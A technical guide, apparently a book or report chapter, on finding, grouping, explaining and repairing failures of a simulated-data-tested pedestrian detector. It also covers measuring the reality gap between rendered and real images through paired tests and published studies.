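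The rules may also reject valid scenes, so the program should store every rejected scene with the reason, and inspectors should check quick renders of a random sample. If the program rejected 4,000 scenes and 6 of the 300 inspected could occur on a real street within the domain, the rules have removed about 80 usable tests. The stored reasons show which rules to loosen.

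## Sort the failures and act on them

Suppose 2,400 failing scenes remain after the developer of the pedestrian detector has removed impossible images and wrong labels. (All numbers for the detector in this section are illustrative.) Many show nearly the same child at dusk. Before deciding what to change, the developer has to find out which failures belong together, what causes them and how large each weakness is.

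### Isolated failures and failing regions

The program first renders 20 new versions of each failing scene. It moves the child and the van by up to 10 centimetres and the sun by up to half a degree, and gives the simulated camera new noise. Scene I from the genetic search, with the half-hidden child in the grey coat, fails in 17 of 20 versions, so it lies in a failing region. A scene with an adult in a patterned coat in front of a hedge at noon fails in only 1 of 20. The original image doesn't count, because the search picked it for its low score. If none of the 20 versions fails, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such small changes cause a miss.

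The size of the region matters because the car is moving. It travels almost half a metre between images, so a miss that happens only within 20 centimetres of one position affects at most one image. The program can also render the next ten images the camera would take. If the detector misses the child in all ten, the car has used up its braking margin, and the failure goes to the top of the list.

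*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) applies the same idea to object detectors on generated street scenes. It makes nine images of each scene from different random seeds and looks for errors that persist across them. Although YOLOv5x6 was state of the art on standard measures, it did worse than FasterRCNN2 and RT-DETR-l on the difficult scenes with two cars.

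Some instability comes from the simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of simulated drives gave varying results, and left them out of its dataset. In a safety test, it is better to mark such cases than to delete them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running tests in two simulators and trusting the results they agree on. This helps catch errors specific to one simulator, but both can share a simplification, such as missing light reflections.

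Single images vary less than whole drives, but they still vary. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) used the game Grand Theft Auto V as its renderer. The game added pedestrians near the camera that were not in the scene description, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Rendering a scene twice with the same random numbers and comparing the two ID maps would expose this kind of problem.

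### Grouping the failures

Every rendered scene comes with its parameters, so the simplest way to group failures is to count them by parameter value. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,400 failures show a grey or black coat. That count means little without the failure rate for each coat colour (failures divided by images tested), which has to be measured on new scenes drawn at random.

Grouping by parameters can only reveal causes that are in the table. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of methods for finding other causes. Some first group images that a neural network represents similarly, and then a person or a captioning model describes each group. These methods can find a pattern that nobody thought of, but the groups may be hard to describe. Others first have a model tag every image with attributes such as "backlit" or "umbrella", and then search for combinations of tags with many errors, which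 gives groups that are easy to understand.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) follows the first approach, with an added step. It uses a vision-language model to turn each test image into a list of numbers, then subtracts the average list for the image's class. For images of people, this removes much of what they have in common and leaves more of the surroundings, such as street, light and weather. The program then groups the remainders, and a model describes a collage of images from each group in five words.

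Surroundings matter for false detections too. *VISLIX* (2025) groups errors by two sets of features, one computed for the detected box and one for a window twice its size. In its example, a detector produced a false detection on three barrels. The larger window showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably caused the error.

Tags capture relations between objects poorly. An image tagged "child", "van" and "dusk" may show the child behind the van or ten metres in front of it. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises tag-based methods for assuming that failures break down into independent tags, and points out that object detection requires reasoning about how objects are positioned. For rendered scenes, the developer can add the relation as a parameter, just as the visible share is already a parameter.

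Groups can also be too broad. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of a group of blond men in which young men and men with rosy cheeks are separate problems. In the street example, "people at dusk" may contain both wheelchair users and half-hidden children, and extra images of the children would not fix the failures on wheelchair users. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) recommends groups that follow the dimensions of the operational design domain, because developers can then collect or reweight training data for those conditions. This is a sensible default, with feature-based grouping as a check for anything missing from the table.

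### Finding the cause

In a rendered scene, the developer can change one parameter and keep the rest fixed. Scene I is a miss, with a score of 0.44. A red coat raises the score to 0.71, a sun height of 15° to 0.66, a visible share of 80% to 0.63, and a lit shop window behind the child to 0.68. Each change alone produces a detection, so the failure has no single cause.

Changing one parameter at a time can also miss a cause. If the coat and the sun are each enough to cause the miss, only changing both removes it. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that several dimensions of the data can affect the result at once, and that separating them requires a detailed description of each image, which is hard to obtain outside synthetic data.

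The developer therefore renders a new test set of 200 scenes for each combination of coat and sun height. Every scene shows a child 15 to 30 metres away who is 50% to 80% visible, and the rest of the scene varies at random. Rendering all 3,200 images takes less than an hour at one second each.

| Coat | Sun at 45° | Sun at 15° | Sun at 2° | Sun at −6° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
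| Patterned | 0% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Grey | 1% | 3% | 21% | 34% |
| Black | 1% | 2% | 18% | 38% |

A decision tree turns such results into a rule. The program tries every possible split of the images into two groups and keeps the one that best separates failures from passes. Splitting by sun height gives failure rates of 16% at 2° and below and 1% above that. Splitting by coat colour gives 15% for grey and black and 2% for the others, which separates the failures slightly less well, so the program splits by sun height first. It then splits each group again. Among the low-sun images, the failure rate is 28% for dark coats and 4% for the others.

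The resulting rule is "grey or black coat and sun at 2° or lower". It covers a quarter of the images and 82% of the failures, but 72% of the images that match it still pass. Adding "less than 60% visible" might raise the failure rate among matching images to 55%, but the rule would then cover only about half of the failures. A short rule with high coverage is better for deciding what to repair, while a narrow rule is better for producing more failing images.

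A rule can also point to the wrong cause. The detector may have trouble with any coat that is about as bright as the background, not just dark ones. To check this, the developer can render a child in a pale coat in front of a pale wall at dusk. If the detector misses this child too, the cause is low contrast, and extra training images of dark coats would solve only part of the problem.

Such rules need testing on new images. Kim and colleagues derived rules from a car detector's results in four traffic situations, using decision trees and a related method called anchors, which looks for conditions that hold near individual examples. They then rendered 500 new images for each rule. The table shows the best rule for each situation.

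| Situation | Failures before | Failures with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car intruding over a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| Car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging, sun glare | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Four cars, one changing lane abruptly | 10.4% | 57.3% |

For the traffic island, the rule was that the other car was a particular model, in one part of the road, and less than 8.84 metres away. Few engineers would have guessed that the detector did worse on close cars. But Kim and colleagues chose the best of four rules on the same 500 images, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. One of the other rules for the last situation gave 9.9%, no better than before. The failure rules also had very low recall, so they missed most failures in the test set.

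### Rules for failures in real photographs

A real photograph has no list of scene parameters, so a decision tree has nothing to work with. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, solved this by searching for simulator images that resemble the failing photographs from the network's point of view. Their method, SEDE, works in four steps:

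1. For each failing photograph, the program computes how much each unit in a layer of the network contributed to the output, which gives a "heatmap". It groups photographs with similar heatmaps.
2. For each group, a genetic algorithm looks for varied simulator images whose heatmaps are close enough to the group's most central photograph to count as members.
3. Two more searches find a failing image close to each of these, and a passing image close to each failing one. The pairs show where the boundary lies.
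4. A rule learner finds the parameter ranges that separate failures from passes. An example rule is that the network fails if the head is turned by more than about 50°.

Fahmy and colleagues tested the method on three networks for cameras inside the car. Two classify how the driver's head is turned, and the third locates 27 points on the face. The three searches took 80 hours on average with the simpler simulator, which took 20 seconds per image, and 400 hours with the more detailed one, which took 100 seconds.

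The photographs formed 31 groups. The method failed to reproduce five of them, one possibly because the people wore jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. For each of the other 26, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new images that matched the rule. The table shows the share of images on which each network was correct.

| Network | Real photographs | Random simulator images | Simulator images matching a rule |
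| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 51.0% | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Facial points, simpler simulator | 80.1% | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

In 25 of 26 cases, accuracy was significantly lower on images that satisfied the rules than on random images, so the rules describe difficult regions of the simulator. The experiment did not measure how many of the failing photographs satisfy the rules. The facial-point network also failed on more than half of all random simulator images, so the simulator itself causes some of those failures. The method is promising for recorded failures of the pedestrian detector, but Fahmy and colleagues did not test it on road images.

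### Four possible responses

*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) distinguishes a network's "insufficiency", a systematic weakness that may stay hidden, from the triggering event that turns it into an error. A developer can reduce the weakness, make the trigger rarer, or keep the error from causing harm.

**More training data** can help if the image contains enough information. One check is whether a person with plenty of time can find the child in it. If so, the developer can record more people in dark coats at dusk, give the existing recordings more weight, or add synthetic images. If the noise hides the child completely, more training won't help.

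**A changed requirement** is legitimate if it follows from the braking problem. At 30 km/h the example car needs about 9 metres to stop instead of 21, so slowing down at dusk would give the detector 12 more metres to find the child. The confidence threshold could also be lowered to 0.35 at dusk, but this would cause more false detections. Raising the visibility limit until the child no longer counts would improve the test results without making the street safer.

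**Another sensor** can cover conditions that are bad for cameras. Lidar emits its own light, so a low sun affects it much less. If the camera misses 28% of children in the failing region and lidar misses 5%, then 1.4% are missed by both, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, since the van hides half of the child from both sensors.

**A narrower operational design domain** works only with conditions that the car can recognise. The car can compute the height of the sun from the time and its position, but it cannot exclude pedestrians in dark coats. The developer would therefore have to exclude low sun whatever pedestrians are wearing, which would rule out many winter commutes. Setting the limit would also need more tests, because the table has no results for sun heights between 2° and 15°.

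The choice also depends on how often the car will meet the failing scenes, and random test scenes don't show this frequency. A rare group of scenes isn't necessarily safe to ignore. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) warns that very rare groups can suddenly become common when conditions change, for example when a manufacturer brings the car to a city with darker winters.

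### Retraining on the failures

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues gave an early demonstration of retraining on failures in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018). Their generator pasted pictures of 36 car models onto 35 road backgrounds. They trained the SqueezeDet detector on 1,500 such images, and it reached about 98% precision and recall on ordinary test images. They then collected images it got wrong, added half of them to the training data and tested the retrained detector on the other half.

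Ordinary augmentation, which crops, mirrors and blurs existing images, improved precision by 4.9 percentage points and recall by 4.5. Adding the failures to the training set improved precision by 14 to 16 points and recall by 6 to 15, depending on how the program had sampled the scenes. Performance on ordinary test images did not drop.

Two weaknesses make the comparison less conclusive. The study had no control that added the same number of new, unselected images from the generator, so part of the gain may come from having more varied data. The test images were also ones the original detector had failed on. Even a second detector trained on the same data as the original would probably do better on them, because it would make partly different mistakes.

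Dreossi and colleagues also kept an "error table" of the features of failing images. Of 500 failures, 13 showed white cars from behind on forest roads, with the other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads, but 13 of 500 failures is weak evidence without the number of such images that the detector got right. Their analysis of numerical features, which finds the direction in which the failures vary most, is inconsistent. They first explain that a large value for a feature means it hardly matters, then take large values for brightness and contrast to mean that the detector is sensitive to them.

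The table still helped find more failures. Restricting the generator to the suspicious combinations produced 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling and 287 for evenly spaced sampling. Retraining on 250 of these images worked about as well as retraining on 750 from the other methods.

Retraining has had mixed results in other studies. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), networks retrained on misclassified images reached about 92% accuracy on validation data, but the simulated car still hit the obstacle, though more slowly. Fahmy and colleagues retrained their three networks on images that matched their rules, and accuracy on real photographs rose by 4.5, 6.1 and 18.7 points. Retraining on the same number of random simulator images changed it by −7.3, −2.7 and +4.5 points. This suggests that choosing the images well matters more than adding many.

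However, the failures came from the same photographs that Fahmy and colleagues used to measure the gains and choose the best of three retrained networks. All the head-pose test photographs showed the same person, so the gains on new drivers may be smaller. The difference between the methods is probably real, because the result for random images was also the best of three.

In robotics, *F4R* (2026) rebuilt real scenes in a simulator and concentrated training on variations in which the robot had failed. The robot then succeeded in 90% of real-world attempts under those conditions, compared with 71% after an hour of corrective demonstrations on the real robot. Gains from this kind of training can therefore carry over to the real world, at least when the simulator starts from a copy of the real scene.

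### Adapting to the renderer

A network trained on rendered failures may learn the renderer's peculiarities instead of the general problem. If the renderer gives every dark coat the same slightly smooth surface, the training program can reduce the error by making the network respond to that surface. The miss rate on rendered images then falls, while real coats remain difficult. The following miss rates show what this could look like for the pedestrian detector:

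| Test images | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failing scenes used for retraining | 100% | 1% |
| New scenes matching the rule, same renderer | 28% | 5% |
| The same new scenes in a second renderer | 26% | 17% |
| 200 real encounters, dark coats at dusk | 24% | 20% |
| Real encounters in other conditions | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Most of the gain disappears when the renderer changes. On the real dusk recordings, misses fall from 48 to 40. If 30 misses became detections and 22 detections became misses, a difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Judging by the last row, the detector may also have become slightly worse elsewhere.

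The source of synthetic images heavily affects how much a network learns from them. *RealDriveSim* (2025) trained the same type of detector on each of four synthetic datasets and tested it on real Cityscapes images. Average precision for people ranged from 27.7 to 61.6.

Validation data can also mislead. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) trained traffic detectors on different mixtures of real and simulated data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole images. The validation score peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell, but performance on two fully real test sets kept rising with the share of real data. A developer who relied on the validation score would have picked a detector that did worse on real data.

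The developer therefore needs real images that were not used for training, finding the failures or choosing between retrained versions. *DriveE2E* (2025) points out that performance also drops between real datasets recorded with different vehicles and sensors, so these images should come from the type of camera the car uses.

Real images alone are not enough, because they contain few of the critical scenes. Retraining may also have shifted the weakness, for example from pedestrians in grey coats at dusk to wheelchair users in rain. A new search can detect this if it starts from new random scenes and has the same budget as the first. The old failures still provide a quick check after every software update, but passing them shows only that those errors are gone.

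Dreossi and colleagues repeated the cycle of search and retraining. Collecting new failures took 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat this increase as an informal measure of growing confidence. That is reasonable for scenes their generator could produce, but all their images came from that generator, so the hours are not evidence about failures on real roads.

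## Check whether synthetic results hold on real roads

After retraining, the pedestrian detector misses 5% of rendered children in dark coats at dusk, but it misses 20% of pedestrians in dark coats in real dusk recordings. (The detector's numbers in this section are illustrative.) Engineers call this difference between synthetic and real results the reality gap.

Burton and colleagues wanted the representativeness assumption written into the safety case. To test it, the developer first has to say what "representative" means, and there are at least five possibilities:

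1. The synthetic image looks like a photograph of the same scene.
2. The network gives similar outputs for both images, for example scores that differ by less than 0.05.
3. The same parts of both images determine the output.
4. The network fails in the same situations.
5. The average error rate is the same.

A developer deciding what to repair needs to know whether the situations that fail in synthetic images also fail on real roads. Estimating how often the car will miss a child requires synthetic and real error rates to match. It is easier to measure whether synthetic and real images look alike, produce similar outputs or lead the network to use similar evidence, but none of these guarantees matching failures or error rates.

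### Rebuild a real scene and compare the verdicts

Paired testing checks directly whether the same situations fail. The developer rebuilds a recorded scene in the renderer and gives both images to the same network:

1. Choose recorded scenes without looking at how the detector did on them.
2. Measure each scene. Lidar gives the positions of the child, the van and the wall, and the date, time and place give the position of the sun.
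3. Render the scene from the same camera position and apply the camera model.
4. Freeze the network, its confidence threshold and its preprocessing, and run it on both images.
5. Apply the same pass rule to both, with true boxes drawn in the same style.

Suppose the developer does this for 200 scenes:

| | Real image fails | Real image passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic image fails | 12 | 13 | 25 |
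| Synthetic image passes | 8 | 167 | 175 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The two verdicts agree in 179 of 200 pairs, or 89.5%, but high agreement doesn't show that the test can find failures. If the renderer's images were so clean that the detector passed every one, the verdicts would agree in 180 pairs and the test would find no failures.

The rows and columns are more informative. Of the 25 synthetic failures, 12 (48%) are real. The other 13 are false alarms, and engineers may spend weeks repairing weaknesses that don't exist on the road. Of the 20 real failures, the synthetic test found 12 (60%). In the other 8 scenes, the detector passes the synthetic test but misses the real person. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls this false confidence. It is more dangerous than a false alarm because the synthetic results don't reveal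 it.

The renderer in this example is still useful because 12 pairs fail in both images. If the two verdicts were unrelated, we would expect only two or three such pairs.

The average error rate is 12.5% for the synthetic images and 10% for the real ones. Thirteen scenes fail only in the synthetic image and 8 fail only in the real one. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance 38% of the time, so the difference in error rates is not statistically significant. Even so, about half of the synthetic failures are false alarms. In the extreme case, 20 scenes could fail only in the synthetic image and 20 different scenes only in the real one. Both error rates would then be 10%, but every repair based on the synthetic failures would target the wrong scenes.

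These percentages are uncertain because they come from so few failures. With 12 out of 25, the share of synthetic failures that are real could be from 28% to 69%. With 12 out of 20, the share of real failures found could be from 36% to 81%. Two hundred pairs are enough to detect a large gap but not to measure it precisely.

The choice of scenes also affects which errors the comparison reveals. Rebuilding only the scenes behind known real failures shows how many of them the synthetic test finds, but not how many false alarms it raises. A developer who starts from synthetic failures and looks for real counterparts will miss the eight cases of false confidence.

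Even with a perfect renderer, the detector's verdicts on real and synthetic images would sometimes differ. If its verdict changes in 6 of 200 scenes between one real image and the next, taken a thirtieth of a second later, its verdicts on perfect synthetic copies would also differ from those on the originals in about 6 of 200 pairs. Measuring this rate first helps avoid mistaking camera noise for rendering error.

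### Easy scenes hide the gap

The overall table also doesn't show which types of scene the disagreements occur in. Suppose 160 of the 200 scenes are in daylight and 40 show people at dusk, in dark coats or partly hidden.

| Scenes | Fail in both | Only synthetic fails | Only real fails | Pass in both | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daylight (160) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 152 | 97.5% |
| Dusk (40) | 8 | 10 | 7 | 15 | 57.5% |

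Of the 153 daylight scenes that pass in synthetic images, one fails on real roads, compared with 7 of 22 at dusk. With these failure rates, unrelated verdicts would agree in about half of the dusk scenes, so the synthetic verdicts there match the real ones hardly more often than chance. A developer who tested mostly in daylight would report excellent agreement and then rely on the synthetic results at dusk.

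The main reason to expect such a pattern is that some scores are close to the limit. If the renderer makes children 0.1 too easy to detect, a child with a score of 0.95 still passes on a real road, but a child with a true score of 0.45 can pass the synthetic test and fail the real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask for shared collections of paired tests that report the complete table and separate routine scenes from those near the limit.

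Few published studies come close to this. One mapping study, which sorts research by topic and method instead of pooling its results, selected 235 studies from 4,195 results in a large publication database. The selected studies measure or reduce the reality gap in tests of driving systems, and 132 of them compare simulation with reality directly or with matched scenes. Measures of sensor data or perception, such as detection accuracy, are the most common (107 studies). Only 34 studies report safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 of them give pass/fail rates or count how often the system had to hand over control.

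The mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers four groups of measures: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Only three studies use all four. Even these may not trace a difference in the image to a changed verdict, and the extracted data can't show how many studies do. The mapping found no public code, data or other material for 188 of the 235 studies (80%), so outsiders can rarely work this out themselves.

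The mapping covers only peer-reviewed papers in English from 2018 onwards, and car makers may have done paired tests that they never published. Its counts show how many papers used a method, not how well it worked. Still, published research offers much more evidence that synthetic images resemble real ones than that they lead to the same verdicts.

### Similar images, different behaviour

Even a rendered image that looks almost perfect can change whether the detector finds a child. With a detection threshold of 0.50, the detector misses a real child who scores 0.49 but detects a rendered copy that scores 0.51, so the rendered image gives false confidence. Small score differences can also change the overall miss rate. Suppose 4% of rendered children score below 0.50 and another 4% score between 0.50 and 0.54. If real scores are 0.04 lower throughout, the miss rate is 8% on real images and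 4% on rendered ones, although the scores in each pair nearly match.

In the preprint *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on how image quality and behaviour are related. They used 96 photographs from the KITTI dataset, together with Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered copy of some KITTI drives in which the virtual camera follows the real camera's path image by image. Ten diffusion models each produced a synthetic version of every photograph, guided by Virtual KITTI's map of object classes. Three networks with fixed weights processed the real and synthetic images. One predicts a steering angle, another marks the area where the car can drive, and the third marks lane lines.

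The model whose images came closest to their targets had the lowest overlap between the drivable areas found in real and synthetic images, 0.38. The highest overlap, 0.58, came from a model whose images were so poor that Safaei and colleagues treat it as a failure. Choosing the generator with the best image quality would therefore have given the worst agreement. However, the targets were Virtual KITTI renders, not photographs. An image close to its target imitated a render well, which may partly explain why the network behaved differently on it than on the photograph.

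### How similar is similar enough?

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, asked whether simulator images can replace real ones when testing networks that steer a car. The test data contained 5,614 images from one recorded drive, with the human driver's steering angle for each. They could not rebuild that drive in the simulator, so they simulated 100 random sunny drives and matched each one to the stretch of the recording with the most similar steering. In 92 cases, the average difference in steering angle was at most 2.5°, and they treated the simulated drive and the matching stretch as counterparts.

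They then ran three public steering networks on both versions and counted the results as consistent if the average errors differed by no more than 2.5°.

| Network | Consistent pairs | Average difference between the two errors | Average error on the whole real drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | 95.6% | 0.7° | 0.9° |
| Komanda | 96.7% | 0.6° | 1.0° |
| Chauffeur | 66.3% | 2.0° | 1.4° |

Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that simulator images are a reliable alternative to real ones, but their results support a weaker claim. Their 2.5° tolerance is about two to almost three times the networks' average error on real images, so a simulator that doubled the error would usually still count as consistent. In a later experiment, they also used 2.5° as the limit for an acceptable error. A network with an error of 0.5° in simulation and 2.9° on the road would pass the first test and fail the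 second, yet the two results would count as consistent.

In every inconsistent pair for Chauffeur, the error was larger on simulator images, a gap that causes false alarms rather than false confidence. Ul Haq and colleagues suspect that Chauffeur had adapted too closely to the texture of real images, much of which Autumn removes in preprocessing. The same simulator was a good substitute for real images with two networks and a poor one with the third, so a developer can't assume that a renderer that worked for someone else's detector will work for their own. The 92 pairs are also less independent than they look, because all the real stretches come from the same video and some may overlap.

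### The right answer for a different reason

A network can give the same output for a photograph and a render while relying on different features in each. For example, a steering network may predict the same angle from the lane markings in the photograph and the edge of the sky in the render. The matching angles would then be weak evidence that its predictions would also match on a road where the sky looks different.

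Safaei and colleagues tried to measure this. For each image, an optimiser looked for the smallest pixel changes that would shift the network's output by a fixed amount. The locations of these changes form a map of the evidence the output depends on. The researchers averaged each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculated how much the maps differed between real and synthetic images.

If similar outputs meant similar evidence, the maps would differ less when the outputs agreed more, giving a strong negative correlation. For drivable area and lane lines, the correlations were only −0.14 and −0.09. For steering, the correlation was +0.22, so the evidence differed slightly more when the outputs agreed better. On 60 other pairs, from two scenes that the generators had not seen in training, all three correlations were between −0.07 and −0.02.

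Such weak correlations could also mean that the maps contain mostly noise. To check this, Safaei and colleagues retrained two copies of the steering network. One learned to read the angle from a small patch in the corner of the image, and the other kept using the road. Both copies matched the original network's output equally well. The first copy's map was concentrated on the patch, at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and it differed from the original's map about twice as much as the second copy's map did. The method can therefore detect a network that gets the right answer for the wrong reason, at least for steering. A similar check on the other two networks did not work.

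Safaei and colleagues also tried to improve the generators. They trained one only to reconstruct images and nine others with additional goals, such as reproducing the network's output or its evidence map. None of the nine came significantly closer than the first to the evidence used on real images. An earlier paper by the same group reported an improvement from a lighter adjustment of the generator, and they can't say which of the changes between the studies explains the difference. With 96 pairs, they could also have missed a small improvement.

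The study is limited to 96 pairs from three scenes, and none of the networks detects pedestrians. A second way of calculating the maps gave a similar ranking of the differences for drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but a nearly unrelated one for steering and lane lines (0.13 and 0.11), so the size of a difference depends heavily on the method. The study also did not check whether the networks fail on the same scenes.

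The pedestrian detector could rely on the same features in a render and a photograph and still give different results. Suppose it relies on the outline of the child's head and shoulders in both images. The outline is sharp in the render, where the score is 0.56, but blurred by noise in the photograph, where the score is 0.46. The maps of these features look alike, but with a detection threshold between the two scores, the detector finds the child only in the render. If this happens in many scenes, the error rates on synthetic and real images differ too.

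The maps are more useful for explaining the 21 pairs with different verdicts. If the map for a false alarm is concentrated on the child's coat in the render but not in the photograph, the developer should check the coat's material. Each map took about a second to compute, far less time than measuring and rebuilding the scene.

### One image or a whole drive

So far, every test has used single images or fixed recordings. In closed-loop testing, the network's output affects the next image. Ul Haq and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in the same simulator, so the reality gap did not affect the result.

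They generated 90 drives that together covered every pair of values for 32 scene attributes, including rain, snow and fog. A network passed a drive in the single-image test if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and in the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

| Network | Passes both tests | Passes only on single images | Passes only in closed loop | Fails both tests |
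| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Between 75% and 80% of the drives that looked acceptable on single images ended with the car too far from the lane centre. In one example, the error was below 1° in every image, but the small errors added up and the car drifted more than 1.5 metres. A test on fixed images can't show this drift because the next image is always taken from the correct position.

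The 2.5° limit probably exaggerates the disagreement. Ul Haq and colleagues derived it for a car at 30 km/h, which would drift one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds with an error that large. At 60 km/h, the car would drift two metres in the same time, so the limit was too lenient for faster drives. They report that halving the limit would not change their conclusion. The three networks also drove poorly, failing 80% to 84% of the closed-loop drives.

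A simulated drive could take 20 to 30 minutes, so it would help to know in advance when the quicker test is enough. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for rules that predict when the two tests agree. The best rule was right 71% of the time, and the rules differed from network to network.

These results apply only partly to the pedestrian detector. A steering error moves the car and makes the next image harder, whereas a single missed pedestrian image only delays braking slightly. The danger is a run of misses. Suppose the detector misses 28% of the children in dark coats at dusk. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be about three in a million. But the coat and the light don't change in the third of a second that ten images take, so the true chance could be much closer to 28%. The developer therefore has to test sequences of images and, for the worst scenes, run the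 complete braking system to see whether the car stops.

Closed-loop tests measure what matters for safety, but they need realistic models of the tyres, brakes and walking child as well as a realistic image. If a closed-loop test and a real drive give different results, the cause may have nothing to do with the detector. It is therefore better to do the paired tests on single images first.

### Two simulators that disagree

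Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) showed in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* how much a test verdict can depend on the simulator. They tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers of pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In the deliberately simple test scene, one pedestrian crosses a straight road from the right, with no buildings or shadows. Only the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed vary.

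Borg and colleagues ran the same genetic search 40 times in each simulator and obtained 400 dangerous scenes from each. They counted a scene as unsafe if it led to a collision or near miss and PeVi had not detected the pedestrian. The rates were similar, with 57.3% of the PreScan scenes and 59.0% of the Pro-SiVIC scenes unsafe, but the scenes were different because they came from separate searches. The researchers then ran each set in the other simulator.

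| Scenes found in | Unsafe there | Of these, unsafe in the other simulator | Safe there | Of these, unsafe in the other simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 164 | 0 |

Only a third of the scenes that were unsafe in PreScan were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, but nine tenths of those unsafe in Pro-SiVIC were also unsafe in PreScan. A developer who checked in only one direction would have judged the agreement between the two simulators to be either very poor or very good.

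Much of the difference between the simulators came from movement. In 125 of the 400 PreScan scenes, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close in Pro-SiVIC. In 83 (30%) of the remaining 275, PeVi detected the pedestrian in one simulator but not the other. Borg and colleagues could not say how much of this was due to the sensor models, the pedestrian's motion or PeVi's software. The pedestrians also differed, as PreScan's was a man who swung his arms as he ran and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman in different clothes who pumped her arms like a sprinter.

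The disagreement also affects the rules that developers derive from failures. In PreScan, most unsafe scenes had a car speed above 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed characterised most of them. The only finding that held in both simulators was that PeVi failed in all scenes where the car drove at 72 km/h or more. The pedestrian detector's rule about dark coats and low sun could be just as specific to its renderer.

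Borg and colleagues had no real drives to compare with, so their study can't show which simulator was closer to reality. It also tested just one system and one pair of simulators.

### From the simulator to a physical vehicle

Few studies test whether failures found in simulation also occur on a moving physical vehicle. The mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues includes *Mind the Gap!* (2023) by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, who compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a virtual copy. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite this as evidence that failures found in simulation may transfer only partially to the physical car. Small cars make such tests affordable because crashes cost little, but their cameras, speeds and surroundings differ from those of a road vehicle, so the share of failures that transfers may differ too.

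Fremont and colleagues (2020) specified scenarios in simulation and repeated matching scenarios with a full-size vehicle to compare the paths taken and the collisions. For the pedestrian detector, this is the most convincing check available, because everything from the lens to the brakes is real. The check should include scenes that passed in simulation as well as scenes that failed, because repeating only the failed scenes can reveal false alarms but not failures that the simulation missed.

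Official virtual tests do not replace this check. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, accepts simulation results under a protocol that also requires physical tests. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the protocol allows idealised perception, meaning that the simulated car may be given the pedestrian's position. Such a test can show that the car brakes in time once it has detected a pedestrian, but not that its camera network would detect them.

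### Scenes that nobody has recorded

Developers use synthetic images mainly to test rare scenes, such as a child stepping out from behind a van at dusk. These scenes are also the hardest to check with paired testing, because recordings contain hardly any real images to pair with the renders. Good agreement on ordinary scenes does not carry over to rare ones, as the daylight and dusk results above show. The developer can narrow the gap in several ways but cannot close it completely with any of them.

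**Staging the scene** is easier for single images than for a whole braking test, because the car can stand still. On a closed street, a child can safely stand half hidden behind a van 20 metres from a parked car. The images lack the car's motion, which makes little difference for a person straight ahead, and the child has to stand in a few positions instead of walking. The light is a bigger constraint, because around the equinox in Stuttgart the sun takes about 50 minutes to sink from 2° above the horizon to 6° below. At five minutes per scene, the team can photograph about ten scenes per evening.

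Suppose the team spends four evenings staging real versions of 20 scenes that failed in the renderer and 20 that passed. If the detector fails on 11 of the first 20, between 32% and 77% of renderer failures also happen in reality. If it passes all of the other 20, up to 14% of scenes that pass in the renderer could still fail in reality.

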